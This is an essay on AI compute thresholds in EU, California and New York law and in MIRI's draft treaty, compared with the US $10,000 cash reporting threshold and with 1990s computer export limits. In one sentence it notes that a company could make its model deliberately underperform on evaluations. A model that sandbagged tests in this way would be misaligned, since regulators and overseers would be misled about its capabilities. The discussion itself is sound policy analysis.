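*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the current thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Developers get more out of each operation by cleaning their data, fine-tuning, and letting models compute for longer during use. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion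 parameters. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because training a small model on far more text can take as many operations as training a larger one.

Her other arguments do not depend on them. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a given threshold is set correctly. Models far below 10^25 already produce toxic text and leak private data, though larger models do so more. And no law or order included a reason for using 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number.

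### Does training compute still predict capability?

More recent evidence partly supports Hooker. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute within each LLaMA generation. At the average slope of these lines, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability score. The best models' scores rise by about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold advantage in compute is worth roughly eight months of progress at the frontier.

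More compute therefore raises scores, but the advantage doesn't last. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in early 2023. Grok 4, which used about 24 times as much compute, scored 2.51 in 2025. The extra compute explains about 0.53 of the 0.91 difference, and better methods presumably explain the rest. GPT-5, a smaller model than Grok 4, scored 2.65.

Several strong models were also trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. MIRI puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and describes both as near-frontier. Qwen-2.5 72B is also below 10^25, but Epoch AI's method wrongly placed it above because it did better on tests than its compute would suggest.

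Training compute still separates models of the same period fairly well, but it is a poor way to compare models from different years, which a threshold left unchanged for years requires.

### What a first filter can correct

Heim and Koessler discuss Hooker's paper and accept that compute may become a worse proxy, but they expect this to happen gradually. They also find the alternatives harder to use. Tests take a lot of work, and a company can choose easy ones or deliberately make its model underperform.

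Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic efficiency. In principle, it would account for better algorithms. But experts disagree about which measure of performance to base it on, and outsiders would need confidential details to check it, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

They would keep training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance, as a first filter before closer tests. Developers could later drop any precautions that the tests showed were unnecessary.

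Later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, so they are a good answer to the complaint that the threshold is too broad. They help less if it is too narrow, because nobody has to test a dangerous model below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model, but it has to learn about it first. In California, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is.

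### An absolute danger or the frontier?

Suppose lawmakers chose a threshold of 10^25 operations because models trained with that much compute might help somebody make a biological weapon. Such a model is no less dangerous when a hundred companies have one, so the law should cover all hundred. As better algorithms provide the same ability with less compute, the threshold should fall.

Lawmakers might instead want to watch the few most advanced developers. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the models of whoever spends the most on compute. A threshold meant to cover only these developers should rise as the largest training runs grow, or regulators will spend more and more of their time on developers who are years behind.

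These aims can justify the same threshold at first, but they soon require very different ones. If a threshold of 10^25 falls threefold a year to keep up with algorithms, it reaches about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If it rises fivefold a year with the largest runs, it reaches about 1.25 × 10^27, which is about 3,400 times higher. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would by then be too high to account for better algorithms and too low to cover only the largest runs.

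| Development | If the threshold marks an absolute danger | If it picks out the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper | Keep it and accept wider coverage | Raise it as the largest runs grow |
| Leaders spend more | Keep it | Raise it |
| Algorithms improve | Lower it | No change for this reason alone |
| Tests show that covered models are harmless | Raise it | No change for this reason alone |
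| Society gets better at preventing harm | Lower it more slowly, or raise it | No change for this reason alone |

The last two rows matter because a threshold aimed at an absolute level of danger does not always need to be lowered. Heim and Koessler stress that the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. Defences may also improve. For example, companies could use advanced models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, though Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may keep the advantage in biology.

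Heim and Koessler also see an argument for raising the threshold when cheaper chips cause it to cover many small developers, since compliance is expensive for them and oversight is expensive for the regulator. They acknowledge that raising it means accepting more risk.

EU legislators seem to have meant the threshold to follow the frontier. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler argue that legislators would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models at a particular time. On that reading, the Commission should raise the 10^25 threshold as the frontier moves. The amendment clause fits this reading less well, because it also lists better algorithms as a reason for change. Heim and Koessler suspect that the clause mentions hardware because of a misunderstanding, since cheaper operations do not make a model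 more dangerous.

California's law also focuses mostly on frontier models. But its findings warn about smaller companies and models behind the frontier. That warning is about how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, and a threshold that rose with the largest training runs would not address it.

### Proposals to lower the limits

Most proposals for low compute limits come from people who want governments to ban large training runs, not just require reports on them. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international ban on runs above 10^24 operations and a new body to update the limit as techniques changed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight later proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify thresholds, with bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.

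MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the strictest of the four. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto.

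MIRI defends such low numbers by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also wanted a margin for how much it expected algorithms to improve in the year or two before a treaty could take effect.

One objection is that limits that keep falling will reach more and more ordinary users. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, accepts that better algorithms would force governments to lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips. He thinks this approach would fail altogether if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that governments would have to monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start.

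By MIRI's own numbers, this could happen within five years. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 NVIDIA H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. If the limit fell threefold a year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. It would reach ordinary home computers in roughly three and a half to four and a half years, or in about two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

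The drafters concede this point. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They propose also restricting research into better algorithms, so that the thresholds would not have to keep falling, though they admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds argued instead that a sensible plan should not depend on enforcing a limit, because enforcement would be very impractical if superintelligence turned out to need only 10^20 operations, or about 27 hours on one H100.

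Without restrictions on research, then, lowering a compute limit would probably buy a few years at most.

### Does $10,000 mark a danger or an unusual sum?

The purpose of the cash threshold is similarly unclear, since the Treasury left no record of why it chose $10,000. The Treasury more likely meant to pick out unusual sums, because the 1945 rule exempted customary business. Little evidence suggests that $10,000 marks a level of danger, since agencies open reports on very large sums only slightly more often than other reports.

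For cash, however, both purposes would have required a higher threshold. If the threshold was meant to represent a fixed amount of buying power, it should have risen from $10,000 in 2002 to about $16,900 by 2023. If it was meant to identify the largest transactions and produce the same number of reports as in 2002, it should have risen to about $13,800, according to the power law fitted to GAO's data. The second figure is lower because large cash transactions, adjusted for inflation, have become rarer.

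Cash has no close equivalent to better algorithms, because a dollar buys less each year while a computing operation achieves more. The closest parallel is the argument behind the $250 proposal, that small transfers can pay for terrorism or fentanyl. If the cash threshold were meant to catch those transfers, $10,000 would have been far too high even in 1972.

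## Is a threshold that widens by itself a case of function creep?

Critics of financial surveillance describe the shrinking value of $10,000 as a hidden expansion of government power. Political scientists would call it policy drift, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effects change with circumstances. That term fits both the cash threshold and the compute thresholds. Function creep is a harsher accusation because it implies that a system has gone beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Definitions differ on whether wider reach alone counts.

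### What each term requires

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase to criticise new technology, yet nobody had analysed it. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". By this definition, what a system does must change in kind, and people must fail to notice how much it has changed. For Koops, that failure to notice separates creep from ordinary innovation, and accusing somebody of creep is a way to demand the discussion that people skipped.

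Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the example of a company that uses a computer system to control who enters its site and later uses it to track attendance. If the company instead kept using the system only at the gate but hired a thousand more people, the system would hold far more data but do the same job. A threshold that inflation erodes looks much more like the hiring than the attendance tracking.

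Other writers define function creep differently. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, a study of police DNA databases, include any change in how a technology is used, especially the addition of new uses. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) stresses that function creep takes a system beyond its mandate without an explicit decision. An eroding threshold widens coverage without a decision, but it is less clear that this goes beyond the mandate.

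*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) offers the most support to critics of the cash threshold. In it, the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi distinguishes the depth of surveillance (how much it reveals about each person) from its width (how many people it can reach), and notes that most discussion of creep is about width. But in his Swedish examples, new laws added the width. An act from the 1970s allowed preventive surveillance of suspected terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Acts of 2007 and 2012 extended such powers much further.

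Policy drift has a less demanding definition. Hacker (2004) applied the term to policies whose effects change although their structure doesn't, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. One of his examples is a 1974 law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause in it exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which made it harder for states to extend health coverage. After that, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause.

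Hacker was writing about social programmes that protected people less and less. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, show that drift can also expand a programme, as happened with American disability insurance. They mention the minimum wage, which loses value when nobody indexes it. The $10,000 threshold loses value in the same way, but this leads to more reporting instead of lower pay.

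Hacker expects drift mainly where officials have little discretion in applying a rule and the political system makes the rule hard to change. The cash threshold meets the first condition, because tellers have little discretion over a number, but it fits the second less well. The Treasury can change the number without Congress, so gridlock in Congress only partly explains why it has stayed the same.

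### The case for calling it creep

Anthony (2026), a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, made the accusation of function creep most fully in testimony to a House subcommittee that May. He argued that inflation brings more transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act every year, even though Congress passes no bill and no agency asks for public comment. He pointed out that $10,000 would buy two new Corvettes in 1970 but buys roughly one engine now.

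Inflation eroding a fixed threshold has the same effect on the customer as an amendment lowering it. In 1972, a bank did not have to report a cash withdrawal of $1,500. In 2023, a withdrawal with the same buying power was about $10,900, and the bank had to report it. If the Treasury had cut the threshold to $1,370 in 1972, the bank would have had to report the $1,500 withdrawal too, but the Treasury would have had to explain the change.

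Inflation lowers the threshold in real terms without the public proposal, comment period or review of costs that an explicit cut can require. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses in certain ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. A small business in California sued, and in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an injunction against the order in the southern part of the state. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction against FinCEN’s border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026), two of the three judges found that FinCEN had probably exceeded its powers and had probably failed to consider the cost to businesses. They also thought it should have published a proposal and taken comments first.

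The $200 order cut the $10,000 threshold fiftyfold. Inflation of 4% a year would take a century to do the same. But FinCEN later issued a milder version that cut the threshold tenfold, to $1,000, which Anthony says affected 3.2 million people in 126 ZIP codes. By 2023, inflation had cut the threshold's real value 7.3-fold for the whole country, and no court had asked anyone to justify that reduction.

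The government also has little reason to correct the erosion. Law enforcement agencies get more reports while banks do the work, and most agencies in GAO's survey expected a higher threshold to harm them. Galvin and Hacker note that those who benefit from drift can prolong it just by blocking updates, which is easier than passing a law and attracts less attention.

Anthony adds that FinCEN adjusts its penalties for inflation but not its thresholds. Federal law requires agencies to adjust their penalties every year and has no such requirement for reporting thresholds, so the difference is weaker grounds for criticizing FinCEN than it first appears. Still, the penalty adjustments show that officials know how to calculate an inflation-adjusted threshold.

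Some of his history needs correcting. The Treasury chose the $10,000 figure, though he writes that the 1970 Act codified it, so the Treasury is more responsible for the erosion than his account suggests. He also measures the erosion from 1945, when $10,000 was worth about $180,000 in today's money. But the 1945 rule let banks leave out customary business, so it would have covered fewer transactions than the 1972 rule even if the two thresholds had the same real value.

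None of this makes the erosion a change in kind, which Koops's definition requires. The best argument that it has become one is that the rule used to cover only extraordinary sums and now covers ordinary ones, such as the price of a used car. That argument has some merit but is easy to overstate, because handling more than $10,000 in cash is still unusual for most Americans. About 40% of CTRs, or some 8 million in fiscal 2023, don't involve a business. That is roughly one report for every 30 of the country's 260 million or so adults, and some people account for many reports.

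### The case against, and how well it holds up

Defenders of the threshold can reply that its purpose has never changed. The Supreme Court's opinion in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) quotes Congress's aim of requiring records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings", and banks still file CTRs for that purpose.

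But almost any official use of financial data would fit such a broad purpose. If the Treasury had required a report on every $50 withdrawal, it could have made the same reply. Kornweitz objects to the whole idea of a proper purpose on similar grounds, because the people with power over a system usually get to define its purpose. An unchanged purpose is good evidence against creep only if it was narrow enough to exclude some uses.

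According to the same opinion, Congress also had a narrower purpose, which was to inform the government of deposits and withdrawals of "large amounts of currency". If "large" refers to buying power, the rule has been moving away from that purpose for half a century.

The Treasury may have meant a fixed number of dollars, whatever they would buy. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1945 and 1972, yet it used $10,000 again, which gives this reading some support. Preserving the original buying power would have required a threshold above $20,000. But officials may have copied the old number without thinking about it. Congress also let the Treasury set the figure by regulation, which would have been a strange choice if it had wanted the figure to last forever.

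### Does knowing inaction amount to consent?

Officials have known about the erosion for years. Members of Congress from both parties raised it with FinCEN at a hearing in 2022, according to Anthony, and GAO measured it in 2024. One can argue that people have accepted a change if they know about it, could stop it and do nothing.

However, inaction is poor evidence of acceptance. Officials may leave the threshold at $10,000 because they like the result, but also because they lack the support to change it or have more urgent things to do. Galvin and Hacker also point out that doing nothing does not preserve the status quo when circumstances are changing. To keep coverage as it was in 1972, officials would have had to amend the rule repeatedly.

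The Treasury's silence shows at most that the Treasury, which receives the reports, tolerates wider coverage. It doesn't show that customers consent, and they have had no proposal to comment on. They could vote for politicians who promise a higher threshold, but Galvin and Hacker find that voters seldom lead campaigns against drift, partly because they would have to compare today's rule with what an updated one would have done.

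Still, the inaction weakens the case for calling this function creep in one way. Koops counts a change as function creep only if people fail to recognise it, and officials can no longer claim that they haven't noticed this one. They are now responsible for it, even if they didn't cause it. A published decision to keep $10,000, with an estimate of how many more transactions it covers and an answer to objections, would be much better evidence of consent than half a century of inaction.

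### What the Supreme Court upheld in 1974

In June 1972, two months after the Treasury issued the $10,000 rule, a bank, several of its customers, a bankers' association and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act in court. They argued mainly that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. A lower court struck down the part on domestic reports, reasoning that the Act would let the Treasury demand details of virtually any transaction, including personal cheques.

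The government replied that the courts should judge the regulations the Treasury had actually issued, since nobody could be punished under the Act without them. The Supreme Court agreed and upheld the reporting rules in 1974 by six votes to three. It found them reasonable partly because they covered "abnormally large" cash transactions. It also noted, against the banks, that companies cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

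The Court never decided whether the rule violated customers' rights. It held that the depositors in the case had no standing to challenge the reports because they had not claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000. Inflation has since pushed more transactions above that threshold, which makes it easier to find a plaintiff with standing.

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, voted with the majority but warned that a "significant extension" of the reporting requirements would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". He wrote that at some point the government would intrude on legitimate expectations of privacy. If these two justices had voted the other way, the government would have lost five to four.

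Anthony believes the country passed that point long ago. The threshold's fall to about a seventh of its 1972 value does look significant when measured by its effects. The rule the Court reviewed also burdened ordinary businesses less than today's does. According to the opinion, it exempted established customers whose transactions were customary for their trade. Exempting such customers is laborious under today's rules.

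Powell's wording is less helpful to Anthony. He wrote about extending the requirements of the regulations, and he worried about how far the Act's open-ended language would let the Treasury go. Inflation extends the effects of the regulations without changing their requirements. A concurrence also doesn't bind later courts, and Powell's own later opinion for the Court in *United States v. Miller* (1976) points the other way. It held that bank customers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. The Supreme Court declined to apply that reasoning to mobile phone location records in 2018, but it has not overruled *Miller*.

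No court appears to have held that inflation turned the $10,000 rule into a significant extension. In the closest ruling, a federal court in Texas found in 2025 that the border order's $200 threshold "likely violates the Fourth Amendment", according to the decision's text on the legal research site Midpage. That ruling was preliminary, and the order had openly cut the threshold to a far lower figure. The Ninth Circuit declined to decide the constitutional question in the California case, the civil liberties site Papers, Please! (2026) reports. In February 2026 a federal court in Florida relied on *Shultz* to reject a Fourth Amendment challenge to a rule on reporting property sales. A customer who argued today that $10,000 is no longer abnormally large would have a weak legal case, despite a serious factual argument.

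### Purpose, reach and decision

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several changes as one. For each change, it helps to ask whether the rule's purpose changed, whether its coverage changed, and whether anyone with authority decided on the change.

The purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act have changed. Anthony describes tax evasion, then drugs, terrorism and, more recently, fraud and immigration. Some of these fit the original wording about criminal and tax investigations. Others needed a new law, and in 2001 Congress added intelligence work against international terrorism to the Act's stated purposes. Inflation caused none of these changes, and Congress could have passed the same amendment even if the cash threshold had risen with prices every year.

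The purpose of the AI threshold has been stable so far, though the rules are new. The EU still uses 10^25 operations to identify models with systemic risk, but the number of models it covers has grown quickly.

It is harder to say whether anyone decided on that growth. EU legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, since they told the Commission to amend it when necessary, but they didn't decide how many models it should cover in 2026. New York's lawmakers chose 10^26 more recently, but if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, that threshold will fall about 3.4-fold relative to them between the governor's signature in March 2026 and the law taking effect in January 2027. At 4% inflation, a sum of money would take about 31 years to lose value by the same factor.

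| Change | Different purpose? | Wider reach? | Did anyone with authority decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation since 1972 | No | Yes | No |
| Treasury's 1987 rule on adding up a day's cash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Congress's 2001 amendment on terrorism | Yes | No | Yes |
| FinCEN's $200 border order | No | Yes | Yes, but probably unlawfully |
| More models above the EU's 10^25 | No | Yes | Partly; legislators foresaw it and left it to the Commission |
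| More models above 10^26 in California and New York | No | Yes | Partly; legislators recently chose the number |

A clear case of creep in Koops's sense would involve both a different purpose and the lack of an acknowledged decision. No row in the table has both. Using bank reports for immigration enforcement may come closest, if officials came to rely on them for that without any public decision. But that would be creep in how agencies use the reports, and it could happen under any threshold.

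The compute thresholds also fail Koops's requirement that the change be hard to notice, because researchers publish counts and forecasts of covered models, and companies follow them closely. Bank customers get no such warning, and many probably learn that the threshold exists when a teller asks for their identity documents.

### Reports on people and reports on companies

A bank files a CTR about a customer, who usually can't find out who later opens the report and has no procedure for arguing that it was unnecessary. An AI developer mostly reports on itself, so it knows what the government has received. It can also hire lawyers, lobby for a different threshold and, in the EU, argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

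Wider coverage therefore harms bank customers mainly through the loss of privacy, which is what most writers on function creep worry about. It harms AI developers mainly through cost, along with the risk of exposing trade secrets. The EU's rules for large models hardly resemble a data-processing system, since most of the duties concern testing and security.

People may also change their behaviour because of what the government might do with their data. Kornweitz describes how Red Crescent workers in Syria became afraid for their safety when the UN's food agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies. The agency said Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data, but the workers feared that the Syrian government would suspect them of spying. The border order had a milder effect of this kind. ABA Banking Journal reports that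 while the order was in force, the business in the California case lost 50% to 60% of the affected customers, who went elsewhere because they were afraid to give their details.

### Does a wide database invite new uses?

Wider coverage makes a database more useful for purposes that nobody had in mind when they built it, which is a reason to expect new uses as coverage grows. Suppose an agency with a new task searches a financial database for 1,000 names. If the database covers 1% of the population, and the names are typical of that population, the agency will find about ten of them. If it covers 10%, the agency will find about 100. In either case, the agency doesn't have to pay to collect the data.

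Sweden provides an example of reuse. In 2008 it gave its military signals intelligence agency the power to collect data from cables crossing the border. After fierce public opposition, the government promised a clear boundary between this work and law enforcement. Naarttijärvi reports that the security service and the national police gained the power to direct some of the collection in 2013, but could not receive intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 Sweden replaced that limit with a rule against using the intelligence in the investigations themselves.

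The American evidence is more ambiguous, because the government planned to share cash reports from the start. The 1972 regulations let the Treasury pass information to other departments in some cases and in confidence. By the time of GAO's study, 327 law enforcement agencies had direct access. Far more agencies had come to use the reports, but their number could have grown just as much if the threshold had kept up with inflation.

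Anthony also claims that police officers have used FinCEN's database to stalk former partners. The headlines he cites describe misuse of police databases, vehicle records and number-plate cameras, and none mentions FinCEN's database. They are good evidence that some officers abuse records they can access, which is a reason to worry about any large store of personal information.

These cases show that governments often find new uses for data they already have, but not that wider coverage makes this more likely. The police might have wanted the Swedish collection even if it had been much smaller. The effect of wider coverage remains a plausible guess until researchers compare how wide and narrow databases were later used. It would matter much less for AI in any case, because a regulator's files on a few dozen companies are of little use for searching the general population.

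According to Kornweitz's summary, Koops recommends that the people in charge of a system regularly assess what it does, discuss any creep, and either justify the change or take steps to make it acceptable. This remedy doesn't depend on whether a threshold that widens by itself counts as function creep.

### Would AI thresholds come to cover small developers?

The argument about creep in AI has mostly been about small companies. In California's 2024 debate over SB 1047, opponents, including investors in start-ups, warned that 10^26 operations sounded enormous but would soon be within reach of small developers as computing got cheaper. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which no small start-up could afford.

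The bill's $100 million test was a good answer to the worry about cheaper computing. Based on estimates for GPT-4, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $200 million in 2023. If the compute that a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, the cost would have fallen to $100 million within two years. After that, the dollar test would have decided which models the bill covered. By 2028, $100 million would buy about 3.7 × 10^26 operations, so a company could use well over 10^26 operations without being covered. The bill would still have covered more companies as more of them spent that much, but not small ones.

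Governor Newsom made almost the opposite criticism when he vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. On that view, a law that comes to cover small developers is working as it should.

California's SB 53 has no cost test for the basic duties. A run of 10^26 operations would cost very roughly $30 million to $60 million in 2026, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The law could therefore come to cover start-ups, as critics predicted, though its revenue test would exempt such a company from the heaviest duties.

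They have a stronger case in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and has no cost or revenue test. Computing for a training run of 10^25 operations may now cost only a few million dollars. Two start-ups, Mistral and Inflection, were already on Epoch AI's list of developers in mid-2025, though both had raised far more money than most start-ups ever do. The list included no very small developers, but some may have been missed.

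The EU's answers to the small-developer objection are weaker than California's. Gathering evidence to rebut the presumption of systemic risk is a bigger burden for a company with ten employees than for Google, and the Commission has not yet raised the threshold.

The accusation of creep has some force here even though the purpose hasn't changed. The safety duties in the EU's code of practice were designed for a small group of companies, and Wiener defended his bill by pointing out how few companies it would cover. If people accept a rule because its supporters assure them that it will stay narrow, the narrowness is part of what they accepted, and a threshold that later covers hundreds of companies breaks that assurance.

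California and New York wrote part of the assurance into law with a revenue test. The test's $500 million threshold is also fixed, but inflation will erode it only slowly.

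## What happened to the performance thresholds in US computer export controls?

In the 1990s, an American company that wanted to sell a computer abroad often needed a licence if the machine was faster than a set limit. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, so officials raised it nearly a thousandfold in about ten years. These controls are the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in AI law. They show how far a threshold can move when officials may revise it at their discretion, as the European Commission can with its 10^25 threshold.

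The Commerce Department set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a computer's rating from its design, using a formula for "composite theoretical performance" that applied from 1991 to 2006. An Intel 386, a common desktop processor around 1990, rated about 6 MTOPS, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

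### Tiers and licences

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, describes how the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers in 1996. Companies could sell any computer without a licence to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, but could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Companies needed a licence to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there, and above 7,000 MTOPS to anyone else.

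The Commerce Department reviewed licence applications with the Defense, State and Energy Departments. A licence typically specified where the computer had to stay and how the buyer could use it, and American officials were supposed to visit to check.

| Set or announced | Limit in MTOPS | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers 2,000) | Tier 3 |
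| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers 6,500) | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

### The limit rose faster than processor speed

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, growing by a factor of about 2.0 a year. The early limits applied to more countries, so 1996 is a fairer starting point. From then until 2002, the tier 3 limit grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year for civilian buyers and 2.1 a year for military ones.

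Processors improved more slowly. Clock speeds rose nearly 100-fold between 1991 and 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which is a little under 1.4 times a year. Clock speed doesn't measure how much a chip does per cycle, but MTOPS ratings also grew 1.4 to 1.5 times a year between Intel's 386, introduced in 1985, and the new desktop computers of 2004, most of which rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

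The limit rose faster than the performance of ordinary computers. In the summer of 1999, one of the tier 3 limits was still below the rating of a fast desktop. By 2002, the limit was 16 to 32 times the rating of a typical 2004 desktop. Officials did not change the tier 3 limits for three and a half years after January 1996, then announced five increases in two and a half years.

### The lowest controllable level

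The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It argued that governments cannot effectively control the export of some computers, and tried to identify the performance level below which control fails. A licence rule does little to stop a determined buyer from getting a machine that many dealers sell, so a limit set below that level imposes a heavy burden and achieves little.

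A limit can also be too high to be useful. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) set out three conditions for export controls to make sense: important military applications need powerful computers, countries of concern are able to pursue those applications, and features of the computers make control possible.

As a hypothetical example, suppose officials cannot control computers below 5,000 MTOPS and a weapons programme needs 20,000. Any limit between the two could slow the programme. If ordinary computers improve until officials cannot control anything below 30,000, no limit will slow the programme, and raising the limit to 30,000 will only reduce paperwork.

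GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1995 study lacked evidence that computers were as uncontrollable as it claimed, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. Without that assessment, officials had an estimate of the lowest limit they could enforce, but not of the highest limit that would still protect national security.

### The 1998 Act and the Power Mac

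Congress restricted the president's discretion in November 1997 through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

The president could raise the 2,000 level only by sending Congress a written report justifying the change and waiting six months. The report had to cover whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

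Apple ran into this waiting period when it released the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. President Clinton had told Congress in July that he would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the change could not take effect until January 2000. Until then, there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not market the G4, according to an Associated Press article quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000).

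The rules did not ban these sales outright. A civilian buyer in China needed no licence for a computer below 7,000 MTOPS unless an agency objected. But waiting up to ten days for officials to consider each customer was impractical for personal computer sales. Apple used the problem in an advertisement, which said that the US government had classified the G4 as a weapon and that PCs with Intel's Pentium chips were "harmless" (Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* reproduces the script).

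The administration had announced the increase a month before the G4 went on sale, so officials knew the technology had advanced, but the waiting period kept the old threshold in force. Congress shortened the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000, and it has not changed since.

### The dispute over 190,000

Computer makers argued that the limits covered commodity goods, and that foreign competitors would take any sales they lost. In August 2001 an alliance of American computer companies wrote to the Commerce Department asking for another increase. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. Such a server rated close to 190,000 MTOPS, and President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002.

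GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked the forecast with the ten companies named in the president's report as makers of these servers. By May 2002 only Unisys was producing one, and some of the others had no plans to. The Commerce Department did not do its own study of foreign availability, because industry had made its case informally. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, so the old limit was blocking few sales.

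GAO's stronger objection was that the report said little about the military uses of computers between the old and new limits and did not assess what China or Russia might gain from them. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they thought they could control. Yet computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

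The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but thought they missed the main issue, which was that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster and do nearly all the same work, including weapons design, though sometimes more slowly. GAO had called the controls ineffective for this reason in 2000, but it replied that clusters were slower and harder to run. Defense Department officials disagreed among themselves about how much that mattered.

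GAO was right that the increase came too early for the market it was supposed to reflect. The State Department's argument was stronger in the long run, since by 2004 most new desktops had ratings close to or above that of a single Itanium. But if clusters had made the limit useless, that was a reason to abolish it rather than raise it.

### Adjusted peak performance

By then the unit of measurement, MTOPS, was also out of date. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become very good at, so it overstated some computers' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which are specialised machines that perform the same calculation on long lists of numbers at once. Calculating some ratings required a manufacturer's confidential data, and even then experts could disagree about the result.

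The Commerce Department said in 2002 that the 1998 Act required it to use MTOPS. But in February 2006 the president sent Congress a justification for a limit in a new unit, and the department switched that April. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had already agreed to the change.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the peak rate R by a weight W, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, then adds up the results:

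APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

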